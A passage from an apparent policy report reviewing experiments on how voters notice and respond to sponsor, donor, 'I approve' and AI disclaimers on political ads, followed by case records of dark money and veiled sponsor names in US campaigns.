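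Only 32% of the first group correctly recalled the standard label, and 59% thought they had seen an ordinary post. In the second group, 84% recalled the larger notice. That is probably close to the highest recall such a notice could get, because Jansen asked people to look closely at the post and kept them on the page for at least 15 seconds, far longer than most people give an ad in a feed. The two notices differed in both design and wording, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

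Jansen and Iris van Ooijen then ran an eye-tracking experiment comparing a targeting notice with another notice in the same misinformation-warning style. They found no meaningful difference in how much people looked at the two. That makes sense, because a notice's design has to catch viewers' attention before its wording can affect them.

A disclosure's position also affects whether people notice it. In a 2016 eye-tracking study by Wojdynski and Evans, cited in *Shielding citizens?*, 90% of people looked at a disclosure in the middle of the screen, 60% at one at the bottom and 40% at one at the top. Facebook's notice sits near the top of the post, and about 41% of Jost's participants looked at it. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different material.

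People who look at a label seem to remember plain wording better. *Shielding citizens?* also cites a 2017 Instagram study by Evans and colleagues, in which 33% of people remembered seeing "sponsored" and almost 62% remembered "paid ad".

People who notice a label may read the ad more critically or move on. Jansen and van Ooijen found that people who paid more attention to the notice thought more critically about the message and looked more at the ad. *Blending in or standing out?* found that people who looked at a label early usually viewed the ad less. Its 152 participants, mostly young adults, scrolled for up to 1 minute 50 seconds through a realistic Instagram feed of 29 posts, including eight real commercial ads. They looked at ads for about 7% less time than at ordinary posts and fixated on them fewer times, about 5 compared with 6.5.

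The evidence that the label itself drove people away is limited. *Blending in or standing out?* reports more than 120 tests of whether an early look at a label or a "shop now" type of button was linked to later viewing time. Of these, 24 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six. About 80% of the links that were at least marginally significant were with shorter viewing. Both this result and Jansen and van Ooijen's are correlations, because researchers can decide what to put on a screen but not who looks at it. Careful people may read notices, read ads and think critically without one causing the others.

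Afterwards the researchers replayed the Instagram users' eye movements to them and asked how they had recognized the ads. Their answers included the way the picture displayed a product (178 mentions), the "Sponsored" label (95), brand logos used as profile pictures (81) and buttons (77). One participant said, "If it looks too perfect, I just assume it's an ad". People who miss a sponsor label can therefore often tell from other clues that a post is an ad, but they can't tell from those clues who is behind an unfamiliar name.

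### Notices that lawmakers proposed

*Shielding citizens?* tested notices based on actual laws and bills. In October 2019, Dobber and colleagues showed 1,331 Dutch adults a 46-second video calling for a €14 minimum wage. The video came from a trade union, the FNV, but the researchers had removed references to the union. One group saw only the video, and nine others also saw a notice. Four of the nine notices each followed one of these: the US Honest Ads Act (a bill), the EU's Digital Services Act (then a proposal), a French law and an Irish bill.

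The researchers then measured persuasion knowledge, meaning how far people realised that the video was an ad and that somebody wanted to influence them. *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*, a 2021 summary by the same team (Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues), reports which of 17 kinds or uses of label 2,424 people noticed on the same union's ad.

| Notice | What it contained | Did most people notice it? | Persuasion knowledge compared with no notice (seven-point scale) |
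|---|---|---|---|
| US Honest Ads Act | A statement that FNV had paid for the ad | No | +0.40 |
| EU Digital Services Act | FNV's name, then a second screen giving the viewer's income, age and gender as the basis for targeting | Yes | +0.33 |
| French law | Included targeting details | No | +0.23, borderline |
| Irish bill | Two screens, including targeting details | Yes | No clear change |
| Dial | A needle between "specific" and "broad", with a line saying that the ad was tailored to the viewer | Yes, narrowly | No clear change |

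The two clear gains are modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. Three of the scale's seven items were about the FNV, for example whether the union had paid for the video. Because the researchers had removed the union from the video, much of the gain may only reflect people having read the payer's name. That still counts as success, because a sponsor disclaimer is meant to tell people who paid.

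Noticing and understanding did not go together. Most people noticed the Irish notice, but it did not clearly improve their understanding, perhaps because it held too much to read. The American notice improved understanding the most, although few people reported seeing it. *Shielding citizens?* may have undercounted the people who saw it, because the study asked whether they had seen information about targeting. The American notice had none, so someone who had read it carefully could truthfully answer no.

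Only 30% of participants in *Shielding citizens?* remembered seeing a notice, even though the notices were white text on black rather than small print. None of the notices changed people's opinion of the minimum wage. One notice lowered their opinion of the ad and another raised their opinion of its source, but with nine notices and four outcomes, chance alone would produce about two such results. According to the 2021 summary, people who missed a notice responded much like people who were never shown one, while people who noticed it had a better understanding of the advertiser's goals.

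Dobber and colleagues also tested traffic lights that, unlike the notices about sponsors and targeting, showed whether the ad's content was true, false or unclear. One version included the words "contains false information". People noticed the traffic lights more readily than text, and a red or orange light made the ad less credible to them. Dobber and colleagues caution that graphic labels suit simple messages better than complicated ones.

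### Party names and small print in Britain

The Elections Act 2022 requires British online political ads to carry an "imprint", a sponsor disclaimer with the name and address of the promoter and of anyone the promoter is acting for. In *Online political adverts*, Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared how much this notice and the more obvious signs of who placed an ad change people's reactions.

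Each participant saw three Facebook ads, on climate change, sex education and shipbuilding. One seemed to come from Labour, one from the Conservatives and one from an unfamiliar group with no evident party. The researchers changed only the account name, logo, web address and "paid for by" line to vary the apparent source.

In the main test, 404 Labour and Conservative supporters trusted an ad 0.51 points more on a seven-point scale when it seemed to come from their own party than when it seemed to come from the opposing party. They trusted an ad with an unfamiliar group's name 0.35 points more than one with the opposing party's name. A party could therefore gain trust among its opponents' supporters by using a veiled sponsor name, a group name that sounds trustworthy but hides who is behind it. People were not clearly more interested in the unfamiliar group's ads than in the opposing party's,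 or more willing to click on them.

Keep Britain Afloat, a group linked to Labour through the trade union Unite, had placed the shipbuilding ad in real life. In Stafford and colleagues' exploratory round, Conservative supporters trusted the ad about as much when it carried that group's name as when it carried their own party's, and more than when it carried Labour's. The climate ad did not show this pattern in either round.

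The researchers then moved the information into the small print. They kept the unfamiliar group's name at the top of each ad and varied only the imprint, which named Labour, the Conservatives, a body affiliated with one of them, or the unfamiliar group itself. The uninformative imprint on the climate ad was "Promoted by Warren Pearce on behalf of Atmospheric Rescue", followed by a London address. The analysis covered 1,108 people, but each person saw only three of the five versions, so the comparison of the uninformative imprint with the opposing party's used 286 of them.

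Party names in small print had little effect. People were not clearly more interested in ads with their own party's imprint than in ads with the opposing party's, nor clearly more willing to click on them or trust them. The only clear difference was that they found ads with the uninformative imprint more interesting and trustworthy than ads with the opposing party's.

This combination is odd because people should have favoured their own party if they had read the imprints, and the uninformative version should have had no advantage if they had ignored them. Readers who noticed that an imprint naming a party contradicted the independent-sounding name at the top of the ad may have felt misled, whichever party it was. The uninformative imprint repeated the group's name, so it would not have caused this reaction. Stafford and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they describe the differences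 as small.

If the explanation is right, small print can reveal a hidden sponsor to the minority who read it. But the rule then gives sponsors a reason to leave the party's name out of the imprint too. British law requires a name and an address, and Atmospheric Rescue's imprint had both.

### How far the results carry

The samples are a weakness, especially in the eye-tracking studies. Jost and colleagues tested students, and *Blending in or standing out?* recruited people in and around a university, whose average age was 25. Older voters may read more slowly or know less about how feeds mark ads, but neither study can show whether they notice or understand labels better or worse. Online experiments such as Stafford's had larger samples and a wider range of ages but could not record where anyone looked.

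People probably pay more attention in the laboratory than at home, so the rates in a real feed may be lower. Jost's participants knew that a machine was recording their gaze, and Stafford's knew that they would see each ad once and then answer questions about it. But each participant saw a given notice only briefly or once. A voter who sees the same ad twenty times has more chances to read its disclaimer, though she may also learn to skip it, as web users learned to ignore the parts of a page where banner ads appear.

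Platforms also change their designs, so the exact percentages may no longer hold for any current platform. Facebook replaced one of the notices in Jost's study between the two halves of the experiment, and most of the other notices date from 2019 to 2022. The finding that many people overlook written notices is more durable. It held on Facebook and Instagram, where the notices blended into the layout, and also in Dobber's imitation of YouTube, where they did not blend in.

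These experiments tested only written notices, so they give no evidence about the spoken disclaimers that Michigan and Florida require alongside the text in AI-made video. They also don't settle how people treat a notice on television, where the ad fills the screen and the viewer can't scroll past it.

### What to expect of AI disclaimers

An AI disclaimer in the same place and typeface as Facebook's sponsor notice should get about the same attention, because viewers have to look at it before they can learn that it concerns AI. In Jost's experiment, about four in ten people looked at Facebook's newer notice, but only 3 of 39 both looked at it and remembered afterwards that one post was sponsored. With the blue frame, 11 of 35 did both. These counts are too small for precise forecasts, but they suggest that roughly one in ten viewers would notice and remember a small AI disclaimer in a feed,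 and perhaps three in ten a conspicuous one.

For a while, people could notice AI disclaimers more often than "Sponsored" labels, because they have had years to learn to ignore the word "Sponsored" and have seen far fewer AI notices.

Missing an AI disclaimer probably matters more than missing a sponsor disclaimer. The Instagram users in *Blending in or standing out?* could often recognize an ad by its picture, logo or buttons. A realistic deepfake has few such clues, so the label may be the only warning a viewer gets.

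To a viewer who doesn't notice the label, a labelled deepfake looks the same as an unlabelled one. Take the earlier example in which 20% of ads contain deepfakes and sponsors label 90% of those. For a viewer who notices every label, an ad without one has about a 2% chance of containing a deepfake. A viewer who notices only 40% of labels sees one on 36% of the deepfakes (0.9 × 0.4), and an ad on which she sees no label has about a 14% chance of containing a deepfake. The chance would be the same for a viewer who noticed every label if sponsors labelled only 36% of deepfakes. Implied authenticity can therefore mislead voters even where nearly every sponsor obeys the law.

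The evidence on wording is weaker, because none of these experiments tested a notice about AI. Short, concrete statements seem the better choice. In the Dutch experiment, people learned at least as much from a bare statement of who had paid as from notices that added targeting details. People could look at a vague phrase such as "in whole or in part" without understanding it, just as Binford's participants looked at the payer's name without learning who had paid.

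A notice stating that the pictured event never happened is closer to Dobber's red traffic light, which people noticed and which made them doubt the ad. The comparison supports the wording of Michigan's deepfake notice over Florida's, but only loosely, because the traffic light was a large graphic with an apparently independent verdict, while an AI disclaimer is usually a line of text from the sponsor.

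## Experiments on sponsor disclaimers: effects on persuasion

Some viewers notice and understand sponsor disclaimers. Political scientists have studied whether disclaimers also change viewers' opinions, mostly with survey experiments. Researchers show the same ad to randomly chosen groups, change only the notice or the sponsor's name, and then ask everyone about the candidates. Because the groups are random, a difference between their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

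Much of this work followed *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed far more election spending by outside groups. The Court also upheld disclaimers in that case, reasoning that they help voters judge who is speaking. The experiments only partly support that reasoning, because the standard disclaimer for an outside group seems to have very little effect.

### The unknown group's advantage

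An attack ad can hurt the candidate who runs it as well as its target, because some viewers dislike the attack and blame the attacker. Researchers call this backlash. A candidate can avoid much of it if allies run the attack instead.

Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, showed people a fictional attack ad and varied its supposed sponsor. The ad worked better when it came from an unknown group than from the opposing candidate. Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, reviews the earlier experiments and finds the same pattern. In one of them, Brooks and Murov (2012) found that the attacking candidate's ratings fell along with the target's.

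Unknown groups can be as persuasive as famous ones. In a 2012 experiment by Weber, Dunaway and Johnson, which Lesenyie describes, an ad credited to an invented group with a reassuring name, Citizens for a Safer America, was as persuasive as one credited to the National Rifle Association among people who already liked the NRA.

In *Attacks without consequence?* (2015), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky looked for the reason. In three experiments, they showed people the same negative ad and changed only its sponsor. Candidates benefited when a party attacked on their behalf, and benefited more when a group did. They concluded that this was most likely because many voters don't connect a candidate with ads that parties and groups run. According to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, they also warned that revealing a group's ideology might not fully cancel its advantage.

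The required statement that no candidate authorised an outside group's ad may add to the problem, because it gives viewers a reason not to hold the candidate responsible. None of these experiments tested that statement on its own.

These findings don't fit well with the theory of source cues. In Lupia's model, a voter who knows nothing about a speaker has no particular reason to follow the speaker's advice. Yet real viewers seem to give unfamiliar groups the benefit of the doubt, much as British participants in a study by Stafford and colleagues trusted an unfamiliar group more than the party they opposed. A disclaimer that names a group viewers know nothing about may therefore satisfy the law without making the ad less persuasive.

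### Telling people who the donors are

If people trust unknown groups because they know nothing bad about them, naming the donors should reduce that trust. Dowling and Wichowsky tested this in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013) and found that people who learned who funded an attack ad became more supportive of the candidate it attacked.

The news site Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013) describes an experiment in which 1,213 participants watched a real ad from Missouri's 2010 Senate race. In the ad, American Crossroads, a group that the Republican strategist Karl Rove helped found, attacked the Democratic candidate, Robin Carnahan. Some participants then saw a list of the group's five largest donors and the amounts they had given. Others read news articles about the group.

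The list made the ad less effective, but a news article naming the top donors had no apparent effect. The most damaging information was an article reporting that the group kept its donors secret. Dowling and Wichowsky compared the list to nutrition labels on food and suggested that voters may pay more attention to campaign finance data in that plain form, though they reported only "some evidence" that the format matters.

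Participants received all of this separately, after the ad had ended. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people respond to donor information once they have it, but much weaker evidence of the effect of a few seconds of text at the end of a commercial.

Ridout and colleagues tested something closer to a real disclaimer. They gave some people the donor information in news reports and others in a disclaimer within the ad, and varied whether the group had small or large donors. Disclosure removed the group's advantage, making its attacks and the candidate's equally effective.

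They also found that disclosure did not favour groups with small donors over groups with large ones. This is strange if viewers use donors as source cues, since a group funded by small contributions ought to look more trustworthy than one funded by a few rich people. Perhaps any mention of donors reminds viewers that somebody paid to persuade them, which would fit the persuasion knowledge model better than Lupia's.

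An experiment published by the Institute for Justice (2015), a libertarian law firm that opposes disclosure rules for ballot measure campaigns, had a less favourable result. Disclosure did not improve voters' knowledge of where interest groups stood on a ballot issue. Some participants could choose what to read or watch from 15 sources, including newspaper articles, a voter guide and campaign ads, and they showed little interest in disclosure data. The firm's position is a reason to treat this result with some care, though the result is consistent with Kang's view of busy voters. The result is also an argument for putting donors' names in the ad itself.

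### Five disclaimers on one ad

Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) write in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* that neither donor study had isolated the effect of the disclaimer itself. They tried to do so by attaching different notices to one ad and comparing each version with the same ad without a notice.

On 1 and 2 March 2016, the researchers recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 40 cents each. Participants read a short description of an invented state senate race between the incumbent, Mike Erickson, and a challenger, James Cook, and rated both men on a five-point scale. They then watched an ad attacking Erickson, which a professional video company had modelled on a real state legislative ad. The narrator accused him of backing a $100 million tax credit for firms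 that moved jobs abroad, voting to give illegal immigrants welfare benefits, and raising his own pay twice.

The experiment randomly assigned the notice at the end of the ad. There were seven versions, and the paper reports on five. Three of the five named the sponsor as "USA Forward", an invented group with the sort of name that many real ones use. All three notices began by stating that USA Forward was responsible for the ad's content.

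| Version | Distinctive wording | Damage to Erickson's rating, compared with no disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | None | (baseline) |
| Standard group notice | "Paid for by USA Forward", and a sentence stating that no candidate had authorised the ad | No clear difference |
| Hidden donors | The standard notice, with the addition that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" | Little or no reduction |
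| Top donors | "Paid for by USA Forward, whose top donors include" two people, Ted Clayton ($3 million) and Miriam Burns ($1.8 million), and two companies, the MFG Corporation ($2.7 million) and Telanova Technologies ($1.1 million) | Less damage, but possibly by chance |
| Candidate | "Paid for and approved by James Cook for State Senate" | Less damage, a statistically clear difference |

The ad lowered Erickson's rating by more than a point on the five-point scale whichever notice followed it, and only 16% of all participants said they would vote for him.

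The standard notice, which outside groups use in federal races, made no clear difference to the ad's effect. The ad's storyboard has the disclaimers in a voiceover, so small print can't explain the result. People probably heard that USA Forward had paid for the ad and thought no less of the message.

Cook's own notice weakened the attack, as earlier research on backlash would predict. The effect of the top-donor disclaimer, which names the group and its largest donors, fell in between. Erickson lost less support with that disclaimer than with none, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

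The results on voting were similar. Erickson did best, and about equally well, after the candidate's notice and the top-donor disclaimer. In both cases Erickson did statistically significantly better than after the hidden-donors notice, but not significantly better than after the standard notice or no notice. USA Forward got its lowest rating from the people who heard about its millionaire donors, but that rating was not significantly lower than with the standard notice.

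Dowling and colleagues concluded that a top-donor rule, like the one already in force in Massachusetts, may be an effective reform. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is thin. If the seven groups were of equal size, each had about 289 people. With support for Erickson around 16%, two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to be statistically clear. A three-point shift would matter a great deal in a close race, but this experiment would probably have missed it. The experiment could also show differences where none exist. Comparing each pair of the five versions on three outcomes (Erickson's rating, the vote and the group's rating) gives 30 comparisons, so chance alone should produce one or two apparent differences.

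The top-donor disclaimer also differed from the standard notice by leaving out the sentence stating that no candidate had authorised the ad. If some people took this omission to mean that Cook was involved, the disclaimer may have partly worked like a candidate's notice.

The donors were also invented, so viewers could not have known what Ted Clayton or Telanova Technologies wanted from a state senator. Any effect must have come from the size of the sums or from the idea of rich backers in general. Donors whom voters recognise might have a larger effect if their own names appear, rather than the names of groups they passed the money through.

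According to the paper, a repeat of the experiment with a nationally representative sample was under way, but it seems never to have been published. The publication list of Ridout (2025), one of the five authors, includes neither the 2016 paper nor a national replication under a recognisable title. The closest entry is a 2019 article with Rhodes, Franz and Fowler on how disclosing dark money (election spending by groups that don't reveal their donors) affects opinions of candidates. Dowling (2019) lists a working paper with Wichowsky evaluating disclosure reforms, which was also unpublished at that point. A paper can stay unpublished for many reasons, but if weak results are less likely to reach a journal, the published experiments will overstate the effects of disclaimers.

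### Announcing that donors are hidden

Heather Gerken, a law professor at Yale, proposed the hidden-donors notice, which she called a "non-disclosure disclosure". Courts might object to forcing a group to name its donors, but a group could hardly complain about having to say that it doesn't name them. Some evidence also supported her proposal, since the article about secret donors had been the most damaging information in the 2013 experiment.

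In the 2016 experiment, the notice had almost no effect. Dowling and colleagues suggest it may be too subtle for the average voter, and that stronger wording might work better. They also mention a flaw in the ad, which criticised Erickson's "special interests" and so may have made all participants think about money in politics, whichever notice they heard.

Studies by Abby Wood, of the University of Southern California's law school, found that voters care about transparency in campaign finance and consider it when choosing between candidates. Candidates seem to agree, at least during primaries, when politicians from Donald Trump to Elizabeth Warren have publicly rejected dark money.

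More likely, the notice left viewers too much to work out for themselves. A news article about secret donors can explain why secrecy might matter, and readers know a journalist thought it worth reporting. Someone who hears half a sentence in a legal-sounding voiceover has to notice it, realize that other groups reveal their donors, and conclude that this one may be hiding something. Timing also partly explains the difference between the two experiments, because people read the article after the ad and answered questions while the article was fresh in their minds.

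### Veiled names on ballot measures

Ballot measures make good tests of sponsor names because the ballot shows no party label beside the question and campaigns often create a committee for a single vote. *Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie, 2020) gives the example of California's Proposition 16 in 2010. Pacific Gas & Electric, a large private utility in the state, gave $46.4 million of the $46.5 million raised by the Yes campaign. It created and paid for a group called Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote, a name that did not mention the utility. The measure still lost, 47% to 53%.

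Lesenyie measured how knowledgeable and trustworthy people thought real campaign committees and interest groups were, then tested different disclaimers on ballot measure ads. In three of the six cases, an ad with a veiled sponsor name won as much support for its side as the same ad without a notice. In some other cases, the notice reduced support. When the notice named the actual donor, people mostly responded according to how credible they found that donor, and they turned against arguments from donors they distrusted.

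Lesenyie concludes from this that rules permitting veiled names make distrusted donors more persuasive. These donors were more persuasive with a veiled name than with their own, but in half the cases they were no more persuasive than with no notice at all. The gain comes from keeping the donor's name out of the ad, and the reassuring name mostly preserves it.

*Reading the Fine Print?* (Lesenyie, 2016), an earlier summary of the research, reports no difference between a veiled notice and no notice in "most cases", and says the campaign name "Citizens for Safety" deceived voters. The published article's figure of three cases out of six is the better one to rely on.

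The summary also reports that people were equally able to recall the sponsor whether its name appeared in the first five seconds of the ad or the last five. This is consistent with the eye-tracking evidence that a notice's position on the screen affects how many people look at it, because a viewer may miss a line at the edge of the picture at any point in the ad.

### "I approve this message"

Negative ads became more common despite the "stand by your ad" provision, which requires candidates to endorse their ads aloud. They rose from 29% of the total in 2000 to 64% in 2012, according to research cited in *How the 'I approve' tagline boosts nasty political ads* (Counts, 2018), an account from the University of California, Berkeley. Much of the increase came from outside groups, whose ads need no candidate's endorsement, but candidates' own ads also became more negative. This is only weak evidence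 that the rule failed, because nobody can know how many negative ads there would have been without it.

In *How Encouraging Niceness Can Incentivize Nastiness*, Jung and Critcher (2018) ran four experiments, with about 2,000 people in all, on how the endorsement affects those who hear it. In the first, 404 undergraduates watched eight television ads from real congressional races. The ads were positive and negative, came from both parties, and covered candidates' characters or policy. The researchers cut the endorsement from half the ads each student saw. The students rated how believable and biased each ad was, and how honest, sincere and qualified its sponsor seemed.

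The endorsement made attacks on an opponent's policies more believable, but it had no consistent effect on positive ads or attacks on character. People also thought better of a candidate who endorsed a policy attack than of one whose endorsement the researchers had removed. A second experiment, in which 338 people read ads the researchers had written, produced the same pattern.

Jung and Critcher attribute the difference between ads to what voters doubt about them. Voters agree that a policy matter such as an opponent's record on taxes is relevant and mainly wonder whether the ad is telling the truth, so a little extra credibility helps. When an ad attacks an opponent over an affair, many voters doubt that the affair matters at all, and an endorsement doesn't change that.

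They give two reasons why the endorsement adds credibility. It suggests that regulators were involved in the ad, which makes it seem more legitimate. A candidate who personally approves a message also appears to be promising that it is true. Critcher told Counts that the association with regulation had the bigger influence.

Endorsements made ads more believable even after researchers corrected people's misunderstanding of them. In two larger experiments, with 639 and 565 people, the researchers told participants that the law required the endorsement and that no regulator had checked the ad's content. Even participants who said the endorsement hadn't influenced them gave higher ratings to ads that had one. The effect also appeared when the researchers invented new endorsements, hired voice actors to read them and told participants that the law required candidates to say them.

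Pacific Standard's *‘I Approve This Message’ Has an Unwelcome Subtext* reports that in the last experiment, the ads gained nothing when a narrator said that Steve Kagan had sponsored and approved the ad, or when the candidate spoke without approving anything, as in "I'm Steve Kagan, and I'm running for Senate". Jung and Critcher therefore suggest requiring a candidate to speak but not to use the language of approval.

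If the link with regulation were the main cause, a required sentence in a narrator's voice should have helped too, and it didn't. The promise explains the last experiment better, while the link with regulation explains why invented endorsements worked when people believed the law required them. Participants may not have thought about regulation unless the candidate's familiar formula, or the researchers, reminded them of it.

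These findings don't necessarily conflict with the 2016 experiment by Dowling and colleagues, in which the candidate's notice made the attack less effective. That notice, "Paid for and approved by James Cook for State Senate," was a third-person statement, the form that added no credibility in Jung and Critcher's work, and it identified the attacker as the target's opponent. Jung and Critcher also asked about the ad and its sponsor, while Dowling and colleagues asked mainly about the target. A real federal ad carries both the opponent's name and a spoken endorsement, so its sponsor probably loses some support through backlash and regains some through added credibility. The net effect could be a gain or a loss.

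There is also evidence against the credibility effect. Kim (2009), a dissertation from the University of Georgia, found that the endorsement caused a backlash against negative messages and lowered people's intention to vote in response to them. An endorsement at the beginning of an ad strengthened positive ads that people saw often and weakened negative ones, and Kim recommended requiring it there. Differences between types of attack can't fully explain the disagreement. If the endorsement helps policy attacks and does nothing for character attacks, a mixture of the two should show a smaller gain, but Kim found a loss.

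Jung and Critcher's four experiments agree with one another, which strengthens their findings, and the dissertation usefully tests repetition. The safest conclusion is that a spoken endorsement sometimes makes an attack more believable, and that policymakers can't count on it to make an attack less believable.

### Invented candidates, paid participants and a single viewing

The most serious weakness of these experiments is that many participants had no prior opinion of the candidates. People who first learn about Mike Erickson from a paragraph of text are easily swayed, which is one reason his rating fell so far. Donor information therefore probably has a larger effect in the experiments than in a real race. The endorsement in Jung and Critcher's research had an effect at least as large as partisanship, but Critcher cautioned that this may sound exaggerated. Participants generally didn't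 know the candidates, and most of the ads didn't mention a party.

In a 2024 experiment, Lesenyie showed 327 students real ads about three California ballot measures: one on the vote threshold for tax increases, one on labeling genetically modified food, and Proposition 16. Some ads had a disclaimer naming the campaign and a well-known group as its major funder. To test the effect of hearing the other side first, Lesenyie had some students read a newspaper-style editorial arguing against the ad before they watched it.

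The editorial moved opinion on all three measures. The disclaimer had a much less consistent effect, and where a credible funder helped an ad win people back, the change was fairly small. The students were mostly liberal, with an average age of about 20, and only 23 were Republicans, so they don't represent the electorate. Still, the result makes sense, because a donor's name is less useful to a voter who already knows a candidate's party and has read about the issue.

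Paid online participants are a smaller worry. Mechanical Turk samples are more varied than classes of students, which the older studies used. Attention is harder to judge. Someone paid 40 cents may only half-watch an ad, or may watch it more closely than a person who sees it during a break in a football game. Lesenyie (2024) points out that a disclaimer helps a voter only if she is paying attention, the notice is visible and she recognises the donor, and that laboratory experiments commonly meet at least two of these conditions. When a voter sees an ad at home, it may meet none of them.

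A disclaimer's effect can be much larger among people who take it in than among everyone shown the ad. Suppose a top-donor disclaimer changes the votes of 6 in every 100 people who take it in. If only one viewer in ten takes it in, roughly the share that noticed and remembered a small notice in Jost's feed, the disclaimer changes 6 votes per 1,000 viewers.

Most of the experiments also showed each ad once and asked questions immediately afterward. In a campaign, people see an ad many times over several weeks and vote long after some of those viewings. Repetition might help viewers remember the sponsor's name, or they might remember the accusation and forget who made it. Only Kim's work deals with ads that people see frequently, and it covers spoken endorsements, not group names.

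Evidence from actual elections is sparse. Dowling and colleagues cite a count by the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, which found that nonprofit groups with secret donors backed the winner or attacked the loser in 63% of the state races they entered in 2014, compared with just under half for all independent groups. The gap could mean that anonymity helped, or that secretive groups preferred to spend on races their side was already likely to win.

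Most of the findings are more reliable on the direction of an effect than on its size. Several teams, using different ads, found that an attack works better from an unknown group than from a candidate. Fewer studies support the finding that the standard group notice changes nothing, but a notice is most likely to work in a laboratory, so one that fails there is unlikely to do better with viewers at home.

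### What the experiments predict for AI disclaimers

A generally worded AI disclaimer, such as Florida's, most resembles the standard group notice and the hidden-donors notice. All three are true statements that leave viewers to work out why they matter. The experiments suggest that such a disclaimer will have little effect on how persuasive an ad's message is, even among people who hear the disclaimer. This prediction deserves moderate confidence because it relies on one unpublished experiment and about half of Lesenyie's cases, and the experiment could have missed a shift of several points.

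Specific information about an interested party had a larger effect, at least when people got it in a form they could absorb. The nearest equivalent for AI-made material would be a notice like Michigan's deepfake notice, shown beside a sponsor disclaimer that names a recognisable opponent. Viewers would then know that the scene is false and who wanted them to believe it. No sponsor experiment tested that combination, so the case for it is an extrapolation.

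Research on backlash predicts that any harm an AI disclaimer does to a sponsor should be greater for a candidate than for an unknown group, because viewers have somebody to blame. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports that researchers at New York University found that AI labels hurt candidates who use generative AI. If groups whose names hide their backers avoid that harm, a labelling rule gives campaigns another reason to leave their most deceptive ads to outside allies.

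A required statement can also make an ad more credible. An AI notice doesn't promise that the ad is true, so it should not add credibility the way a candidate's personal approval does, but its association with regulation might. Someone who hears a legally required notice about an AI-made factory scene could wrongly assume that an official has checked the ad's claim about lost jobs. Telling people that regulators had not checked the content didn't remove the effect in Jung and Critcher's experiments, so adding an explanation may not help. A notice read by a narrator, with no words of approval from the candidate, seems safer, because a narrator's statement added no credibility in their last experiment.

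## Case records and audits: how sponsors avoid being named

In the experiments, researchers put the sponsor notices on the ads. Real sponsors who prefer to stay unknown can often leave the notice off or use a name that means nothing to voters, usually without breaking the law. Since the 1970s, when lawmakers have closed one gap in the sponsor rules, much of the campaign money has moved to another.

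### Ads that never say "vote for"

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court worried that a vague campaign finance law would deter people from discussing politics. It therefore limited the reporting duty for independent spenders to ads that expressly urged people to elect or defeat a particular candidate. Some courts then applied the duty only to ads that used one of a short list of "magic words", such as "vote for" and "elect". Under that test, an ad that attacked Jane Doe's record and told viewers to call her and complain counted as an issue ad, so election law didn't require its sponsor to reveal anything.

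Spending on such ads rose from at most $150 million in the 1996 election cycle to more than $500 million in 2000, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McConnell v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2003). Holman and McLoughlin (2002), in *Buying Time*, put the 2000 figure at just over $200 million, probably because they counted only issue ads they judged to be about an election. They also showed why the test caught so little, since 90% of candidates' own ads in 2000 did not use the magic words, even though candidates gained nothing by avoiding them.

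Issue advertisers often chose misleading names. Citizens for Better Medicare was a platform for an association of drug manufacturers. Republicans for Clean Air, which advertised in the 2000 presidential primary, consisted of two brothers who spent $25 million.

Congress responded in 2002 with a test based on dates. Groups must now report television and radio ads that mention a federal candidate and run within 30 days before a primary or 60 days before a general election. The Court upheld the test in *McConnell*. Sponsors can still avoid it by advertising earlier, though not by changing a few words.

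The Wesleyan Media Project (2025), which tracks political advertising, listed the 20 outside groups that aired the most television ads in the 2024 federal races. Five were nonprofits that don't name their donors, and all five had stopped by 9 September, three days after the 60-day window opened. The largest, One Nation, has ties to Senate Republican leaders. In the three weeks after Wisconsin's August primary, it ran 3,700 spots in the state's Senate race for nearly $4 million, and it didn't have to report any of that spending. It aired its last ads on 4 September.

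### Nonprofits that don't name their donors

The Court assumed in *Citizens United* that the public would see who paid for the new election spending, but many nonprofits don't have to name their donors. In *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, an analysis for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Massoglia (2025) counted more than $1.9 billion of dark money in the 2024 federal elections, up from $1 billion in 2020. About $1.2 billion of it helped Democrats and $664 million helped Republicans. One nonprofit, Future Forward USA Action, which backed Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris, supplied about a sixth of the total.

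Most of this money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they operate independently of candidates.

| Where the dark money went in 2024 | Amount | Why donors stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | $1.3 billion | The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the nonprofit doesn't report its own donors |
| Online ads | $315 million | Groups need not report online ads unless they expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate |
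| Television ads | $242 million | Most ran outside the reporting windows and avoided the magic words |
| Spending that nonprofits reported to the FEC | $43 million | The nonprofit reports what it spent but not who gave the money |

Spending that nonprofits report directly to the FEC peaked at about $309 million in 2012 and fell below $25 million in 2022. Anyone who followed only those reports would wrongly conclude that dark money had nearly disappeared.

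According to Petry (2026) in *Money in Politics Roundup*, the House has repeatedly passed bills that would make groups name their major donors, but none has become law.

The FCC already has a rule that could help identify hidden sponsors. Under the Communications Act of 1934, broadcasters must announce who paid for an ad, and FCC regulations require the payer's "true identity". Reuters' *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective*, a 2016 opinion article by Meredith McGehee of the Campaign Legal Center, describes how the agency used the rule in 1996. The FCC found that Fairness Matters for Oregonians, a committee advertising against a cigarette tax, was a front for the Tobacco Institute. McGehee wrote that the agency had essentially stopped enforcing the requirement since then. A Brennan Center study of television ads from the late 1990s found that a quarter did not clearly and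 legibly identify their sponsors.

### Passing the money along a chain

An ad names the super PAC that paid for it, and the super PAC's report lists its donors. If a donor is a nonprofit or a shell company, the public usually can't trace the money any further.

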